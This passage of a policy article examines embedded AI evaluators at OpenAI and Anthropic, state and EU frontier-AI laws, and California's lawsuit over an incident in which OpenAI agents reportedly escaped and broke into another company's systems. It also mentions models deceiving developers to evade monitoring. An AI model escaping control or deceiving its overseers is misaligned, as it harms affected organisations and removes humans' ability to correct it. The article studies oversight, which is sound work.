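| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training by studying models' internal workings | Researchers placed inside OpenAI | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

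Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee would therefore find it hard to report a broken pledge discreetly.

The agreement contains useful protections. OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because they were unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to describe these limits as essential. Even then, readers won't know what the missing evidence was.

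Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will report which requests OpenAI approved or declined. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive an unredacted version of the findings. The committee can therefore learn about problems in internal models that the public cannot, and it can require safeguards or halt a release. But it belongs to the foundation that controls OpenAI, so it is not an outside regulator.

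Critics think that OpenAI has not kept Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI recently fired three safety employees, who all say the company is retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved.

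The critics are right about the original wording, since few employees are limited to discussing their work with approved colleagues for six weeks. But Altman's pledge had no deadline, so OpenAI can still describe the pilots as a first step. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027 that would cover how test results inform release decisions.

Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They cover how models behave and how good the tests are. This gap matters for a public track record because the assessments could reveal serious dangers and still leave the public unsure whether OpenAI kept its word.

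It is too early to judge what embedding achieves. Transluce was due to start in early December, so its six weeks run into January, and Apollo's four months run into 2027. METR was already reviewing Anthropic's reports before it was embedded, so its latest reviews are hard to attribute to the new access. A better test will come when an evaluator finds that a company broke a pledge it thinks it kept.

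### What the law adds

The law now requires some publishing and reporting that used to be voluntary. The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, explain material changes within 30 days, and publish a report with each new frontier model. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report certain dangers.

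Other states have also acted, Illinois through SB 315 and New York through the RAISE Act. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The table compares these duties with those in the European Union and with the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September.

| Instrument | Main duties | Date | Maximum penalty |
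|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | In force from January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Assess and reduce severe risks; report serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days under the Code | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
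| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Maintain internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Signed 29 September 2026 | None |

The reporting duties would probably not have revealed all the incidents of 2026. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer could argue that neither provision covers a model that broke into another company's systems without hurting anyone.

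Reporting deadlines also start only when a developer discovers an incident or learns that its model was involved. A company that notices a breach after three months can report it the next day and be on time. The reports go to officials, and California's Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised summaries, so the law may inform governments without helping customers compare developers.

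The penalties are small for the largest companies. At a run rate of $47 billion a year, Anthropic earned $1 million about every 11 minutes. A fine of 3% of turnover would be much larger, about $1.4 billion at the same run rate. The European Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act's binding duties. It also asks for independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with some exceptions. It states that evaluators need appropriate access but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

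On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, in the state's first major case against a developer over such an incident. The suit relies on older law, namely the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his allegation that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls and constant oversight. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has been open about its efforts to fix the problem. No court has ruled on the allegations.

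The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe only $200,000. The other remedies could cost far more, because Bonta also wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from those practices. If he wins, false public assurances about safety would become much riskier for developers. Their lawyers would probably respond by replacing specific assurances with vague ones.

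The case has already added the figure of more than 80 incidents to the record. It came from what OpenAI told the Attorney General's office, which had served the company with an investigative subpoena in October. A subpoena is much harder for a company to ignore than a journalist's question or a survey.

The White House accord has no comparable force. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public. But the accord may have had some influence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its new assessments support its commitments under the accord. OpenAI promised embedded evaluators two weeks before it signed, so the accord can't be the reason for the whole programme. Mowshowitz worries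 that OpenAI is using the accord's weaker commitment to replace Altman's stronger one.

### Lenient auditors, secrecy and weak standards

Auditors who depend on the company they inspect have a reason to please it, as factory auditors did in Gujarat. Anthropic pays Accenture for its work and has run a joint business group with it since December 2025. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the labs they assess. According to a report cited by Mowshowitz, Goodfire's host, OpenAI, considered buying it for over $5 billion and Goodfire refused.

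METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, which helps. It can afford this because it raised commitments of around $71 million from other sources in six months. However, the developer can still decide whether to invite it again. The Gujarat trial suggests a stronger arrangement, in which someone other than the developer assigns the evaluator and pays it from a common fund. Random assignment would be hard at present because there are only a handful of qualified evaluators, but a government or an industry body could at least stop developers from replacing an evaluator because they dislike its report.

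Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison describes the access well but the independence less well, because a bank does not choose its examiners, and they work for an authority that can order the bank to change.

Critics sometimes underestimate the case for letting companies keep some things secret. Openness can help attackers and competitors. Evaluators are also targets for theft, so a developer that shares unreleased models with more organisations has more places to protect. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believes they obtained no sensitive information.

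This is an argument for secure offices and careful redactions, but not for preventing evaluators from describing what they couldn't check. Transluce will document its working conditions using a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. If every evaluator did so, readers could compare a broad investigation with a narrow one instead of treating both as independent approval.

Gallagher's objection, that an audit achieves little if the developer wrote the standard, is harder to answer. An auditor can truthfully report full compliance after the developer has removed a demanding promise, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment. METR's review of the February Risk Report partly avoids this problem because it assessed whether the evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion, not just whether Anthropic had completed the required steps. A developer cannot avoid that test by rewriting its policy,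 but it can still proceed if the reviewer finds that the evidence does not support its conclusion.

Writing stricter standards into law would address this, but they could quickly become outdated. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues for flexibility in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He proposes that governments authorise and oversee private bodies, which would set standards and certify developers that choose to take part. In return, those developers would be protected from liability for harm customers cause by misusing their models. Private bodies could revise a test as soon as it stopped being informative, rather than waiting what might be years for a legislature to act.

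Ball's argument is strong for technical tests, because a fixed list of dangerous capabilities or a required score on a particular benchmark could be useless within a year. The weakness of his proposal is that developers could choose the most lenient certifier, as borrowers may have done with rating agencies. Government oversight would have to prevent this, so officials would need enough expertise to recognise a lenient certifier before an accident exposed it.

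Some inspection rules, however, do not need to change with each generation of models. Examples include a right to interview any employee in private and a duty to tell affected organisations about a breach within days.
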